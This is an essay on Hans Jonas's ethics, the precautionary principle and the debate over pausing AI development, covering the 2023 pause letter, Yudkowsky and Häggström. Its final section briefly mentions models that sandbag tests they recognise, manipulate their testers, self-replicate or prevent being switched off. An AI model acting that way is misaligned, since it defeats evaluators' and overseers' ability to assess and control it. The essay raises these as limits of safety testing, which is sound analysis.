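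Stich (1978), in *The Recombinant DNA Debate*, noted that defenders of gene research seldom claimed an unlimited freedom of inquiry. Their opponents usually raised the claim to refute it, which is easy because researchers may not, for example, feed plutonium to small children to see what happens. Singer also thought it plainly wrong to harm people in the course of research.

Singer and Jonas disagreed mainly about applications. Singer argued that scientists can take responsibility for the uses of knowledge only once they have the knowledge, and that demanding responsibility earlier is a sham. Jonas discussed the atomic physicists, who could say after Hiroshima that they had produced the knowledge and others had used it. He found this defense plausible but too simple, because theory and practice have merged. Singer is right that nobody can list the uses of a discovery before it is made. But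 people who pay for research usually have some use in mind, and the researchers generally know what it is.

The 1976 argument makes researchers answerable for what they do, but it does not settle how strictly society should control an experiment. A sealed laboratory might satisfy the argument as well as a ban would. Forbidding a line of research altogether requires a stronger argument, such as the wager argument Jonas published three years later.

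### The precautionary principle in law

German lawmakers had begun to deal with uncertain dangers in another way. The Federal Immission Control Act of 1974, which deals with pollution and noise, required operators of industrial plants to avert known dangers and also to take precautions (*Vorsorge*, or taking care of something in advance) against harmful effects, above all by using up-to-date technology to limit emissions. In the 1980s the West German government relied on this *Vorsorgeprinzip*, or precautionary principle, when it made power stations cut their sulphur emissions while scientists were still arguing about why the forests were dying.

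The principle spread internationally in the following years, and its best-known wording dates from the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. In Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, governments agreed that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. This commitment is modest because governments can still decline to act for other reasons, such as expense, and the word "cost-effective" allows them to consider costs from the start.

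The European Union put the principle into its founding treaty in the same year without defining it. The European Commission tried to make up for this in a communication of February 2000. It said that regulators first needed a scientific evaluation that gave reasonable grounds for concern. Their measures then had to be proportionate to the level of protection they wanted and consistent with those they had taken in similar cases. They also had to examine the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, and to review the measures as the science improved. The Commission thought a total ban might sometimes be the only possible response, but it warned regulators against aiming for zero risk.

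The Commission treated the burden of proof similarly. Makers of medicines and pesticides already had to show that their products were safe before selling them. The Commission accepted that regulators might ask the same of other producers case by case, but declined to make this a general rule. The 1998 Wingspread Statement, signed by activists and scientists, went further and said that whoever proposes an activity should bear the burden of proof. Most of the philosophical criticism concerns strong versions like this one. The weak Rio version is hard to object to, but also hard to base a decision on.

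### What the principle owes to Jonas

Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, writes that scholars generally accept that Jonas laid the theoretical foundation of the precautionary principle. But the German act is five years older than Jonas's book, so he can't have been the source of the legal idea. He more likely gave people who already favoured precaution a philosophical argument for it. Guillaume (2019), in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*, notes that Jonas himself used the word *Vorsicht*, or caution.

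Guillaume thinks the precautionary principle differs considerably from Jonas's ethics. The legal principle is a way of managing particular risks, while Jonas proposed an absolute duty towards the future. Lawmakers make their measures provisional because they expect science to resolve the uncertainty, but Jonas thought the uncertainty about remote effects would never go away. Economic considerations also moderate the legal principle, and Guillaume considers it too weak for dangers to the whole planet. He doesn't think Jonas's ethics is ready for use either, because it is hard to fit into democratic procedures.

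The contrast between how the legal principle and Jonas's rule handle revision seems a little overdrawn. Suppose regulators ban a pesticide because it may be killing bees, and five years of research show that it is harmless. The legal principle requires them to lift the ban. Jonas's rule could give the same kind of result without itself changing, since it prohibits only gambles that endanger humanity as a whole, and people can change their minds about which technologies do that.

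The Commission and Jonas differ much more over weighing harms against benefits. If the pesticide does kill some bees but saves a harvest, the Commission's regulators may weigh the loss against the gain and allow it. Jonas would let them do this, because neither outcome puts humanity at stake. When humanity is at stake, he forbids the comparison, however large the benefit. A government could therefore apply the precautionary principle for decades without meeting a case that Jonas's ban covers.

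Abramovay (2016), in *A heurística do medo, muito além da precaução*, uses a plan to cool the planet by spraying particles into the atmosphere to illustrate a question the precautionary principle leaves open. Supporters of the principle would ask for research to reduce the uncertainty before anyone tried the plan. On Abramovay's reading of Jonas, people must also ask whether they ought to take charge of the climate at all, which better measurements can't settle. Abramovay draws on the French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy, who starts from the gap Jonas saw between people's power and their foresight. In Dupuy's view, people have a duty to predict the future but can't, and no statistical technique will change that. If he is right, people need a way of choosing that doesn't depend on probabilities.

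### When both choices can end in catastrophe

The best-known rule of this kind is maximin, under which you choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Someone who follows maximin never buys a lottery ticket, because the worst outcome is losing the price of the ticket.

The rule looks like a natural way to make Jonas's thinking precise, but it breaks down when every option has a catastrophic worst case. Stich gives an example from the gene debate. A germ from a laboratory might kill people on a vast scale. On the other hand, the climate might change, and people might then need to alter their crops quickly to prevent a famine. If they had banned gene research, they wouldn't know how. A government in 1977 that considered just these two possibilities would face this choice:

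| | A laboratory germ would cause an unstoppable epidemic | The climate will change, and only altered crops can prevent famine |
|---|---|---|
| **Allow the research** | Catastrophe | Famine averted |
| **Ban the research** | Life goes on as before | Catastrophe |

If the two catastrophes are equally bad, both rows have the same worst outcome and maximin doesn't favor either option. Comparing the second-worst outcomes could break the tie, but the decision would then depend on whether averting a famine is better than life going on as before, which seems like the wrong basis for a decision about two catastrophes.

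The problem with maximin is worse if the catastrophes are not quite equal. Suppose the epidemic would kill 1 billion people and has a 1 in a million chance of happening if the research continues, while the famine would kill 900 million and has a 1 in 10 chance of happening if the research stops. The expected deaths are then 1,000 with the research and 90 million without it. Maximin still favours the ban, because the epidemic would kill more people and maximin ignores the probabilities.

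The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein made this into the best-known criticism of the precautionary principle, most fully in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Sunstein's paralysis objection is that every option carries risks, so a strong precautionary rule forbids acting, not acting and everything in between. A regulator who delays a new drug for more tests protects patients from its side effects, but other patients may die without it. A country that closes its nuclear power stations may burn more coal. The strong principle therefore gives no guidance, even though people feel that it does.

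Sunstein attributes this feeling to how people perceive risks. They notice dangers they can easily call to mind, feel losses more keenly than missed gains, and tend to assume that nature is benign. The rule then seems to give clear advice because they apply it to only one set of risks. This is a problem for Jonas, whose heuristics of fear asks people to imagine what a technology could destroy but includes no matching exercise for what might go wrong without it. A person who followed his method faithfully would probably consider only the harms of using the technology.

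Someone could repair this by applying the method to both options. People would try to picture the famine as vividly as the epidemic, and would find that they care about both. But they would still have to choose, and fear would no longer help them.

Sunstein still accepted a narrower precautionary principle for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, provided that people also consider the downsides of precaution. This brings him closer to Jonas, but they disagree about whether those downsides could ever be large enough to justify taking the risk.

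### Pascal's other gods

Stich mainly criticized what he called the doomsday scenario argument. According to this argument, even a low-risk gene experiment might conceivably produce a killer germ, and since nobody can prove that the chance is zero and the loss would be enormous, all such research must stop. A trade union spokesman argued this way in 1977, saying that if a scenario like that of *The Andromeda Strain* (a novel about a deadly microbe) had even the smallest possibility of occurring, people had to assume that it would.

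The doomsday argument depends on prohibiting anything that might possibly lead to catastrophe, a principle hardly anybody could live by. A chemist's next new compound might be a carcinogen that nobody can contain, and experiments with pollination might breed a weed that ruins the world's grain. Stich compared this reasoning with Pascal's wager. Pascal considered only Christianity and atheism, and left out the possibility of a jealous god who damns people for being Christians. If every possibility counts, the wager supports belief and unbelief equally, and the doomsday argument likewise gives no more reason to ban research than to allow it.

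The philosopher Neil Manson made the same comparison in a 2002 article on how to formulate the precautionary principle. He found that every version has three parts: the damage, how much people must know about the link between the activity and the damage, and the remedy. If people need to know only that the damage is possible, the principle defeats itself, because the remedy might also cause a catastrophe.

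Jonas's rule fits Manson's scheme. The damage is the loss of humanity's existence or essence, the remedy is to leave the venture alone, and the knowledge required is that the danger is well grounded. This last condition saves Jonas from the comparison with Pascal, as long as people can tell a well-grounded danger from a fantasy. They can rule out a jealous god who punishes Christians, but a laboratory epidemic is harder to classify.

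Stich suggested breaking such a danger into steps. For an epidemic to happen, researchers must create a dangerous bacterium, it must escape, it must survive outside, and it must compete with microbes that natural selection has already made very good at living there. People can test escape and survival by experiment. For the other two steps, Stich would take the highest estimate that any responsible scientist gives. With invented figures of 1 in 10 for creation, 1 in 1,000 for escape and 1 in 100 for each of the others, the risk per experiment is

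0.1 × 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00000001

or 1 in 100 million. If the benefits outweigh the risk even on these figures, they will outweigh it on any lower ones.

Each step's probability has to assume that the earlier steps have happened. A bacterium tough enough to survive outdoors is probably also better than average at competing there, so multiplying separate averages would underestimate the risk. The number of experiments also matters, because small risks add up. The method works only for disasters that somebody has thought of. Stich conceded that many people were more worried about unforeseen ones, and that no data could help much in estimating their likelihood.

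Stich took more seriously a different principle, which would stop any activity unless people know with considerable assurance that the chance of disaster is very low. He called it conservative and thought it odd that it ignores benefits, but he did not dismiss it. It is close to the current idea of banning a technology until its developers have shown that it is safe. The comparison with Pascal does not apply to it, because people can meet its condition for nearly all everyday activities. The paralysis objection still partly applies, because sometimes nobody can give that assurance about stopping an activity either.

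### Two repairs, and whether Jonas could accept them

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner offered a more careful defence of maximin in "A Core Precautionary Principle" (2006). He recommends the rule only under three conditions, which he borrows from the political philosopher John Rawls: the people deciding have no reliable probabilities, they care little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and the other options have outcomes that they could not accept. Gardiner adds that the outcomes have to be realistic, which excludes fanciful threats such as jealous gods.

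These conditions remove the contradiction shown in the table, but they also make the rule apply to far fewer cases. If the famine is a realistic possibility, a ban doesn't guarantee an acceptable minimum, so maximin doesn't apply and people need another way to decide. Even without the famine, gene research might not meet the second condition, because although a healthy person with enough to eat may care little about the gains, someone with a hereditary disease won't.

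Jonas could accept most of this. His demand for well-grounded dangers is much like Gardiner's demand for realistic outcomes. His remark that people can live without the greatest good is a version of the second condition and has the same weakness, because some people can't live without the cure they are hoping for. He also gave priority to the bad prognosis because knowledge is poor. But he could not accept unreliable probabilities as a condition for the wager argument. He would refuse a gamble with a known 1% chance of human extinction, whereas Gardiner's conditions no longer justify maximin once the probability is known.

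The philosopher Daniel Steel responded to the paralysis objection in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). He requires a precaution to be proportionate, meaning both consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the version of the principle that supports it does not also count against it. To check this, people decide how much evidence a danger needs before it counts, then hold the precaution's own dangers to the same standard. Efficiency means preferring the less costly of the precautions that pass this test.

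The events of 1974 show how this might work. If the bare possibility of catastrophe is enough to rule out an action, a total ban on gene research fails, since the ban might lead to famine. A higher standard would require a plausible mechanism that scientists can describe. Putting a toxin gene into a gut bacterium meets that standard, because people know what the toxin does and where the bacterium lives. It's much harder to describe how delaying that experiment by a few months would cause a catastrophe, so the narrow deferral passes at a standard that people could use. A permanent ban on the whole field does less well, because over several decades the loss of knowledge becomes a more serious danger. Efficiency would then favour sealed laboratories over a ban wherever they give enough protection.

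Jonas should be able to accept consistency. If a precaution put humanity at stake, his principle would count against it, and he would have to compare the two dangers, as he would with the approaching asteroid. He could also accept efficiency, since it applies only to the choice between measures that are already justifiable as precautions. But the Commission's cost-benefit examination goes further, because it allows regulators to conclude that a risk is worth taking. Jonas rules out that conclusion when the stake is total, so he can accept Steel's idea of proportion and still reject the Commission's.

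Both repairs still require judgement about evidence, so people who disagree about whether a danger is realistic, or how plausible its mechanism is, will get different answers from the same principle.

### The charge of technophobia

Some critics make a more basic objection, that Jonas was afraid of technology. The French philosopher Gérard Lebrun, who was influential in Brazil, called him a technophobe in a 1996 essay, an accusation that Oliveira reports at length. Lebrun thought Jonas treated technology as a demonic force that governments must bring back under control. He objected that the people who would stop a technology do not understand it. He added that frightened people forget that engineers will have to repair the damage by building clean engines and finding new sources of energy. He thought Jonas's imperative would paralyse technical initiative if people followed it to the end.

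Luc Ferry, a philosopher and former French education minister, was ruder. In *L'innovation destructrice* (2014), quoted in Martínez Barrera's *"Inteligencia artificial". Ontología y ética* (2023), he complains that people are now afraid of everything, including tobacco, microwaves, Turkey and phone masts. He says that fear, once considered childish, now passes for the first step towards wisdom. He blames the "damned" precautionary principle and Jonas's book, which he calls the Bible of Germany's ecologists. He argues that a Greek philosopher would have found the idea that fear leads to wisdom grotesque, because fear makes people stupid and selfish. His model of the wise man is Ulysses, who had overcome his fears.

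Ulysses is an unfortunate choice. Before sailing past the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths, he had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore him if he begged to be let go, because he didn't trust his courage. He had listened to a warning, imagined what would happen and restrained himself while he still could, which is quite close to what Jonas recommends.

Oliveira defends Jonas by arguing that fear, for Jonas, is a method, and that people need a great deal of science to use it properly. Jonas saw technology as part of the human vocation and wanted ethics to guide it. Oliveira also complains that Lebrun relied heavily on two articles by another critic, Bernard Sève, as Lebrun admitted in a footnote. Abramovay similarly reads Jonas as asking for innovation guided by ethics, and denies that this means paralysis.

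This refutes the charge that Jonas was hostile to technology as such. He would certainly have accepted the defence, because he wrote that he did not want fear to paralyse anyone. But Ferry also has a point about how frightened people behave. Abramovay begins his article by conceding that fear and guilt are among the worst obstacles to action against global warming. Apocalyptic scenarios tend to make people draw closer to their own group and defend the way they live. If so, fear may help a careful person discover what matters but be a poor way to persuade a whole society.

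Drawing on Ferry, Martínez Barrera argues that we should meet AI with courage, including the courage to speak plainly in public. He bases this partly on the claim that an artefact never takes the initiative, and says that ChatGPT, for example, will never ask a question. That reason no longer holds, because chatbots now routinely ask questions and AI agents choose their own steps through long tasks. His advice may still be good, but it doesn't settle whether to go ahead with AI, since it can also take courage to stop a project when everyone else wants to continue.

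Lebrun's question about who should apply the brakes is harder to answer. Oliveira replies that Jonas wanted the restraint to come from within technology and never imagined a council of sages. Yet Oliveira also quotes Jonas as wanting to bring the technological gallop under "extratechnological" control, which sounds like control from outside technology. In the political chapters of his 1979 book, Jonas considers whether a well-meaning tyranny, helped by what Plato called a noble lie, might be necessary to halt an ecological crisis. Dinneen interprets these passages as warnings, meant to frighten people into changing voluntarily before force becomes the only option. Dinneen may well be right, but a literal reading is also understandable.

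The gene moratorium suggests a less alarming answer. The researchers understood the work better than anyone and stopped some of it themselves, so Lebrun's complaint about ignorant outsiders did not apply. The NIH could withdraw its grants from people who broke the guidelines, but it had no authority over privately funded work. Singer wanted the government to extend the rules to everyone. She also thought ordinary people could help decide. When Harvard wanted to do some of the research in Cambridge, Massachusetts, the city set up a review board of residents, who studied the matter for months and recommended allowing the work with extra safeguards. Singer said their report should quiet doubts about whether the public can deal sensibly with complex technical questions.

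## 2023–2025: The pause letter and the arguments for a pause that cite Jonas

In January 2017, AI researchers met at Asilomar, the conference centre where the biologists had met in 1975, and drew up principles for their own field. One was that advanced AI might profoundly change the history of life on Earth, so people should plan for it with matching care and resources. Six years later, the signatories of an open letter quoted this principle and complained that no such planning was happening.

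The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It is dated 22 March 2023 but, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), came out a week later, about two weeks after OpenAI released its model GPT-4.

The signatories asked all AI laboratories to immediately pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, to cover all the key developers, and to be imposed by governments if the laboratories could not arrange it quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit. Research on existing models could continue, with more of it devoted to making them accurate, understandable and aligned.

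"Pause Giant AI Experiments" also sets a condition separate from the six-month halt, that developers should build powerful systems only once people are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. The larger the possible effects, the stronger the grounds for confidence must be. This conditional ban is closer to Jonas's rule than the six-month halt is, but it differs in two ways. A "manageable" risk could include a small chance of extinction, which he would forbid, and he wouldn't require a technology to have positive effects as long as it left humanity intact.

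The letter called for safety rules that would make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Prosecutors have to meet this standard in criminal trials, and here developers would have to meet it. As a precedent, the letter cited the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which say that AI systems should not pose an unreasonable safety risk. That is a much weaker requirement, since a system can pose a real risk that regulators consider reasonable.

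Neither Jonas's name nor the word "precaution" appears in the letter or its notes. The signatories come closest to his wager argument when they ask whether we should "risk loss of control of our civilization". They added that unelected technology leaders must not make such decisions, which leaves open whether elected governments may, whereas Jonas thought that nobody may. Their examples of technologies that society had paused before were human cloning, inheritable changes to human genes, experiments that make viruses more dangerous, and eugenics. They left out the gene moratorium of 1974, which is probably the closest precedent.

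By 5 May 2023, 27,565 people had signed the pause letter. They included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers, as well as the economist Daron Acemoglu, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. Unlike Berg's group, which put off experiments in its own field in 1974, most of the signatories were not training giant models themselves. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which were among the companies most likely to train one, did not sign.

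No moratorium followed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where to pause. He also said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, so the company may have followed part of the request for its own reasons. Musk launched a competing AI company, xAI, the same year. Globernance's *Moratoire artificiel* (2023) had already raised suspicions that other interests lay behind the letter and that six months was both too long and too short. A commentator in the Taipei Times (2023) asked who would stand for humanity during the halt while laboratories elsewhere carried on, perhaps in secret.

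In May 2023 Altman did sign a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, another American non-profit. Its signatories wanted the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 researchers, executives and others signed, according to Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. They did not ask anyone to stop anything, so company leaders could agree with the pause letter's signatories about the danger and keep building, which Jonas thought people who took such a danger seriously could not do.

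### Bengio's precaution and Yudkowsky's forecast

Bengio signed the letter the day it came out, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, a notice from Mila, the research institute he founded. He gave his reasons in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*. He thought companies were speeding up at the expense of the precautionary principle and ethics because ChatGPT's success had sharpened competition and less careful firms were gaining an advantage. He added that he probably would not have signed a year earlier.

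His fears were more ordinary than the letter might suggest. He worried about what malicious or careless people might do with models like GPT-4 and their successors, particularly to manipulate public opinion, and about power concentrating in a few hands. He thought it technically wrong to suppose that GPT-4 would become autonomous and threaten humanity. He expected little from a six-month pause but compared the effort to climate policy, where every step in the right direction helps even if it comes late.

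Bengio's precaution also differs from Jonas's in how it treats uncertainty. Bengio would weigh every risk by its size and estimated probability, giving distant risks less weight because they are more uncertain. Jonas thought we should heed the worse forecast precisely because distant effects are uncertain. Bengio's position is therefore closer to the European Commission's. Someone who holds Bengio's view could drop the demand for a pause if the probabilities turned out to be low. The view is also much less demanding than Jonas's, since it requires no metaphysics and no absolute ban.

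Invoking the precautionary principle doesn't settle whether to pause, either. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) examines whether the principle obliges states to regulate AI. It reports fairly strong support for recognising the principle in international law, but the principle's exact meaning and what it requires of governments remain unclear.

Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign the pause letter because he thought it asked for too little. He explained why in *Time* on 29 March 2023, in an article headed "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down". *Entre a destruição e a redenção* (Henriques, 2025) sets out his argument. Yudkowsky holds that the decisive moment comes when AI becomes more intelligent than people, and that a laboratory might pass that point without noticing. He argues that nobody knows how to make such an AI care about human beings, and that if somebody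 builds one under anything like present conditions, the most likely result is that everyone on Earth dies. Researchers could not learn from this failure as they normally do, because none of them would survive it.

Yudkowsky thought a six-month pause would be useless, because AI had taken more than 60 years to reach its current level and making superhuman AI safe could easily take another 30. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium, under which governments would shut down the large computing clusters, cap the computing power anyone may use for training, and track every specialised chip sold. He said governments should be willing to destroy by airstrike any data centre that broke the agreement.

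Someone who shares Yudkowsky's forecast doesn't need Jonas's rule to justify stopping. If disaster is the most likely outcome, almost any decision rule favours stopping, including a comparison of expected benefits and losses. Jonas's rule makes a difference to people who think Yudkowsky is probably wrong but can't rule out that he is right.

### Henriques's defence of a halt

Fernando Henriques, a philosopher at the Federal University of Alagoas in Brazil, wrote his article for such people. He admits he lacks the technical knowledge to defend Yudkowsky's forecast and argues from Jonas's ethics instead. His article is the fullest defence of an AI moratorium that relies explicitly on Jonas.

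He first objects to the word "technophobe", which puts anyone with doubts on the defensive. He prefers to distinguish critics, who want limits on technology, from dogmatists, who accept its unlimited growth as fate. These labels are hardly fairer, since someone can oppose a moratorium after careful thought.

Henriques then asks his readers to accept Jonas's imperative as an axiom, which he expects anyone who has looked after a child to find easy. From there he follows Jonas through the heuristics of fear to the priority of the bad prognosis. He uses the Portuguese word *temor* for fear because the more usual *medo* suggests a fright that paralyses. He concludes that people should pause AI because it might destroy humanity. He stresses that this danger is only possible, but thinks the possibility is enough on Jonas's terms.

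He ends by comparing two mistakes. If the critics are right and nobody pauses, you and your children die and no later generation is born. If the believers in technology are right and people pause anyway, the only cost is an interruption to technical progress and capitalist competition. Filling in the two cases he leaves out gives this table:

| | The critics are right about the danger | The believers in technology are right |
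|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | Humanity survives | Progress stops for a time, needlessly |
| **Continue** | Everyone dies | AI's benefits arrive sooner |

The table makes the argument look simpler than it is. Pausing is better in the first column and worse in the second, so the choice depends on how likely each column is and how much each mistake costs. Henriques reports a survey from 2022 in which the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power, through failure to control AI, at 10%. If extinction has a 10% chance and would kill the eight billion people now alive, the expected deaths from continuing are

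0.1 × 8 billion = 800 million

and a pause that prevented them would be worth a very high price. If the chance is one in a million, the expected deaths are 8,000. Delaying a single important medicine could cost that many lives. The comparison is therefore convincing at 10% but not for every danger that is merely possible, and Henriques weakens his case by resting it on possibility. Jonas required the danger to be well grounded. Without that requirement, anyone could draw the same table for the television broadcasts that might attract hostile aliens.

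The upper left cell assumes that the pause works. If the pause had only a 5% chance of preventing a disaster that would otherwise happen, it would still save 40 million expected lives at the survey's figure, so even a pause that would probably fail could be worthwhile. But a pause might also make disaster more likely, and the table leaves out that risk. Yudkowsky's proposed air strikes, for example, could do this if the data centre belonged to a nuclear power.

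Henriques also assumes that delay does almost no harm, which is more plausible for six months than for the halt he defends. Yudkowsky's estimate implies a halt of about thirty years, and many people alive now would die before any benefits arrived. A short pause would do little harm but may achieve little, while a pause long enough to solve alignment may do a great deal of harm. Henriques's argument assumes that a pause could be as harmless as a short one and as effective as a long one.

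Whether a halt could ever end also depends on what he means by possibility. In his abstract, he says that people should restrain new technologies until they have enough data to dismiss the bad forecasts. Developers might one day meet this condition. But if the mere possibility of disaster justifies the halt, the halt would never end, because no data could show that a disaster is impossible. The letter's standard of reasonable doubt would suit his argument better.

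More surprisingly, Henriques leaves out Jonas's wager argument. Henriques's case depends on wrongly proceeding being far worse than wrongly delaying, so it gets weaker as the harm from delay grows. Jonas's argument doesn't weaken in this way, because he thought nobody may stake humanity for the sake of an improvement, however large. Someone who believes that AI would soon cure most diseases therefore has a good answer to Henriques's table, but that belief doesn't answer Jonas's argument.

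Henriques doesn't expect anyone to act on his conclusion. He quotes the American journalist Ezra Klein, who observed that if one company or country slows down, its rivals speed up.

### A wager argument without Jonas

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who signed the letter, comes closer to the wager argument without mentioning Jonas. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines you in the back of a taxi with your two closest relatives. A bridge ahead has begun to lift, and the driver offers to jump the gap. You would say no to a jump that would save five minutes but have a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car.

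Häggström compares this with Altman's decision whether to release GPT-5. He notes that nobody knows the probability of disaster in Altman's case, that eight billion lives are at stake instead of four, and that Altman, unlike the driver, hasn't asked his passengers. He thinks each difference calls for more restraint. He seems right about consent, but the larger stakes are less decisive, because the possible benefits of a widely used AI model are also much larger than the driver's five minutes. His essay is dated 6 August 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5 the next day. Humanity's survival is only weak evidence that the release carried no risk, because survival was also likely if the risk was a few per cent.

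Unlike Jonas, Häggström accepts that some risks of extinction are too small to matter. He considers a chance of 1 in 10³⁰ far smaller than the risk that crossing a street will set off a global catastrophe. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction a person would accept for the sake of AI. His own is 2%, partly because AI might save people from other dangers. Häggström declines to give his but says it is far below the present risk, which he puts at 10% or more. He also warns against applying the figure to each new model separately. At 2% per release, humanity would have less than an even chance of surviving 35 releases.

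Häggström thinks developers need democratic consent rather than the consent of every individual, since an individual veto would stop almost all large projects. Jonas would not accept either kind of consent as permission to put humanity at risk. But Häggström's argument has a practical advantage, because people need to agree only that a few companies should not be allowed to take a large risk with everybody's lives. They can agree to that whether or not they think humanity has a duty to exist. Häggström used to argue from the value of future generations, but now considers this an impractical detour when the danger may be only a few years away.

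### Other readers of Jonas

TheCollector's essay on Jonas and AI reaches a more hesitant conclusion than Henriques does. It describes both the open letter and Altman's testimony to the US Congress as in line with Jonas's advice to heed the prophecy of doom. This is fair to the letter, at least in spirit, but it fits the quoted remark from Altman less well. The remark is only about spending time talking about how to meet the challenges, whereas Jonas wanted the bad forecast to decide what people do. The essay also questions whether a halt could be enforced, since someone with bad intentions would always carry on. It concludes that everyone is responsible to some degree, from governments to a programmer working alone.

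Spreading responsibility so widely doesn't fit Jonas well, since he tied responsibility to power. Experts seem to agree with him. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, which looks for agreement among participants. They held the developers of general-purpose AI most responsible for dealing with the risks, and gave governments, regulators and standards bodies high ratings too. They rated users and the people affected as moderately responsible at most. One expert pointed out that those people have neither the agency nor the leverage to reduce the risks, which in Jonas's terms makes them more like the infant than the parent.

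Writers in other languages have also applied Jonas's ideas to AI ethics. In 2018 a contributor to the journal of FIfF, a German association of computer scientists for peace, drew on the heuristics of fear to discuss autonomous weapons. An arms manufacturer or a dictator may find such weapons useful, but the potential victims will judge their usefulness differently. Ngono and Tambanga (2024), in *Réflexion sur la responsabilité de l’IA à partir de la théorie*, apply Jonas's theory of responsibility to AI, starting from robots, self-driving vehicles and the prospect of machines with human-like intelligence. *La Última Frontera de La Filosofía* (2025) draws on Jonas to explain why people must secure humanity's future, and on the British philosopher Derek Parfit for tools to reason about that future. Such a duty supports a moratorium only if AI endangers humanity and a halt would help.

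Armin Grunwald, who works on technology assessment in Karlsruhe, draws a different lesson from Jonas in *Digitalisierung und Künstliche Intelligenz*, the abstract of a talk. He stresses that Jonas saw the greatest ethical problem in technology that works properly. Millions of working cars help to change the climate, for example, while a breakdown only annoys the car's owner. Grunwald has in mind equally gradual harms from AI and other digital technology to democracy, social cohesion, the labour market, individuality and how human beings see themselves. Most of these harms are hard to measure.

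This is at least as faithful to Jonas as Henriques's reading, because the imperative protects genuine human life as well as survival. But it gives little support to the pause the signatories wanted. If people gradually stopped forming their own political opinions because a chatbot did it better, a halt to training larger models would leave that chatbot in use. Rules about how schools, employers and political parties use AI would do more. The same problem applies to two of the letter's four questions, those about propaganda and job losses, since the models that existed in March 2023 could already write propaganda and do some office work.

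A defender of the pause could correctly reply that larger models speed up slow harms and that a halt gives people time to adapt, but this supports a slowdown as much as a halt. The wager argument doesn't help the case for a halt either, because a society that notices it is losing its judgement can still try to recover it. At some point it might be too late to recover it, but nobody can say when, and there is no single training run to forbid.

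### Skynet and the pool of worry

Agar and Vilaça (2025), in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, suspect that people fear superintelligence too much because it makes a good story. They take the term "charisma" from the sociologist Max Weber, who used it for leaders who seem to have exceptional powers, and apply it to dangers. Their main example is Skynet, the AI that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films. They compare it to the Siberian tiger, which people care about far more than the sandy blind mole-rat, although both are endangered.

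This matters, they argue, because people have what the psychologist Elke Weber calls a "finite pool of worry." If people worry more about a rogue AI like Skynet, they will worry less about climate change, which those in rich countries experience mostly as bad weather.

Agar and Vilaça distinguish good reasons to worry more from things that merely make people worry more. In the television series *The Last of Us*, a fungus that infects people destroys civilisation. The series may frighten viewers, but it is not evidence of a real threat, and no fungus of the group it depicts infects mammals. Finding one that infected mice would be a good reason to worry more. Agar and Vilaça accept that ChatGPT was a reason to worry a bit more about superintelligence, but attribute some of the remaining increase in worry to films.

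They don't estimate how likely a hostile superintelligence is, so they can't show that people worry about it too much. Some dangers that feature in films are also real, such as pandemics. They also don't measure whether worry about AI has reduced worry about the climate. Even if attention is scarce, a pause needn't take up much of it. Halting the largest training runs would save some electricity, and a government could do it while working on climate change.

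The objection is more serious for the heuristics of fear, which Jonas meant for distant dangers that people do not readily fear. People already fear a hostile AI like Skynet. If they rely on their existing fears, they will focus on the dangers that sell films. To follow Jonas, they would have to make the most effort to fear the dull dangers, including most of those on Grunwald's list.

Agar and Vilaça propose something similar, which they call "imagination insurance", though they don't mention Jonas. Before setting a premium, a travel insurer lists everything that could go wrong on a holiday, from lost luggage to kidnapping. They think humanity should likewise list as many causes of extinction as it can before using evidence to decide how much to worry about each. It should also ask people whose ideas of the future don't come from Hollywood. Agar recalls visiting Tonga in 2019, where people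 thought about their future in ways entirely unfamiliar to him.

### Whether AI meets Jonas's conditions

AI falls under Jonas's ban only if the developers' foresight is poor, the harm would be irreversible and humanity itself is at stake. The first condition is the easiest to establish. Developers test their models for dangerous abilities before release, but Häggström gives three reasons why such tests can't rule out disaster. No finite set of tests covers everything that users will try, and people kept discovering new abilities in GPT-4 for months after its release. A model that recognises a test may also deliberately do badly, so testers have to trust the model whose trustworthiness they are trying to establish. Finally, testers have to run a model in order to test it, and one that was dangerously good at manipulation could manipulate them. Better isolation might reduce this last problem,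 but it wouldn't help much with the other two.

He also points out a resemblance between two technical reports. In 1946 three physicists reported that a nuclear explosion was very unlikely to ignite the atmosphere, but they called for further work, although the first nuclear test had already taken place. In its report on GPT-4, OpenAI judged that the model probably could not yet copy itself and gather resources on its own. It called for further research and released the model.

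Whether harm from AI can be reversed depends on the model. A company can withdraw a harmful chatbot that runs on its own machines, and people can often repair the damage. They could not repair it if an AI system prevented them from switching it off. Häggström argues that nobody knows beforehand which model will be the first with truly dangerous abilities, so the sane course is to assume that it is the next one. But someone could have said this about every model so far, including ones that could barely write a paragraph. The assumption becomes more reasonable as models become more capable, which supports setting a limit somewhere but not at any particular level of capability.

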